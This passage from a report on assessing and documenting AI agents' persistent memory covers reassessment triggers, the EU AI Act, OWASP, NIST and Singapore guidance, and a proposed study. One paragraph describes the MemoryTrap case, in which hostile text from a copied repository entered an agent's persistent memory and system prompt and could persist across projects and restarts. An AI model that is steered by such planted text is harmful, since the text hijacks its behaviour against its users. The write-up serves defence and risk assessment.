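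### When to assess again

The firm should repeat the relevant parts of the assessment when:

- the developer changes the model, the extraction prompt or the position of entries in the prompt;
- the assistant gains a new source, such as text messages, or a new power, such as making payments;
- more people or agents share a store;
- an expiry rule changes, or the developer introduces compaction;
- a test fails, or someone reports a leak or a false entry;
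- the shared store has doubled in size since the last test.

The last condition matters because the failures that Al-Tawaha and colleagues reported increased even though the software stayed the same. IMDA also recommends a process for managing changes, since a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

A security flaw in Claude Code shows how much it can matter where memory entries are placed. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes an attack that Cisco researchers called MemoryTrap. A developer copied a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. Hostile text from the project then entered the agent's persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt, where it could influence other projects and survive a restart. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version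 2.1.50. This change reduced the risk, so an assessment of an earlier version would need repeating, as would tests of how reliably the agent follows its memories.

### What laws and guidance ask about memory

The EU AI Act's technical documentation rules are binding, but only for high-risk AI systems. Once they apply, Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to document the system's purpose, version, architecture, testing, cybersecurity and risk management, and to keep the document up to date. Annex IV has no separate item for an agent's memory. A provider could hardly explain an agent's architecture without mentioning its memory, but could describe that memory very briefly.

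The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The firm's 180 days would fall just short. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to address feedback loops. It isn't obvious whether saving entries counts as learning when the model's weights stay the same.

An assistant that drafts emails and plans repairs is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be. The GDPR applies to the firm in both cases because the entries contain tenants' personal data.

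OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is voluntary guidance. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains that the category covers false or misleading content planted in the context window or in longer-term stores, such as summaries and saved results. He recommends isolating and encrypting memory, validating content before storing it, and logging where it came from. Some of his slides show a release candidate that calls the category "Memory & Context Injection", so an assessment should state which edition it used.

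An assessor who checked only ASI06 would find the Brightwell email but miss Mrs Adeyemi's leak and Ms Laurent's lost instruction, because neither involves an attacker.

Sotiropoulos's slides are on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, but they are not NIST guidance. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers AI systems in general. The seven steps above can fit within its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but it has no list of questions about agent memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites NIST and EU publications from 2024 to support more specific controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. It recommends that agents by default keep little, and only what people can review and revoke. This is the paper's own recommendation, not a legal requirement.

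Singapore's framework is also guidance. Version 1.5 is dated 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. IMDA lists memory as a core component of an agent and includes external knowledge sources in its definition, so a product manual that the agent only reads could count. The framework recommends limits on access, human approval at important points, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework also recommends analysing threats such as memory poisoning. Users should also learn what the agent can do and which data it can access.

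A firm can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, for example with the clause "Shared entries take effect only after the office manager confirms them".

### Whether documentation improves decisions

The experiments by Al-Tawaha, Yang, Dash and their colleagues support the case for recording how an agent writes and retrieves memory entries, because those choices changed the results. The experiments tested only agents, so they can't show that a better memory description helps an assessor make a better decision.

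A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same agent with several known flaws. One group would receive a product page and the other a full memory description, with equal time and the same access to the agent. The researchers would count the flaws each group found, the false alarms it raised and the controls it chose. They would also need to include an outdated answer in a description, to see whether assessors check it or copy it into their reports.
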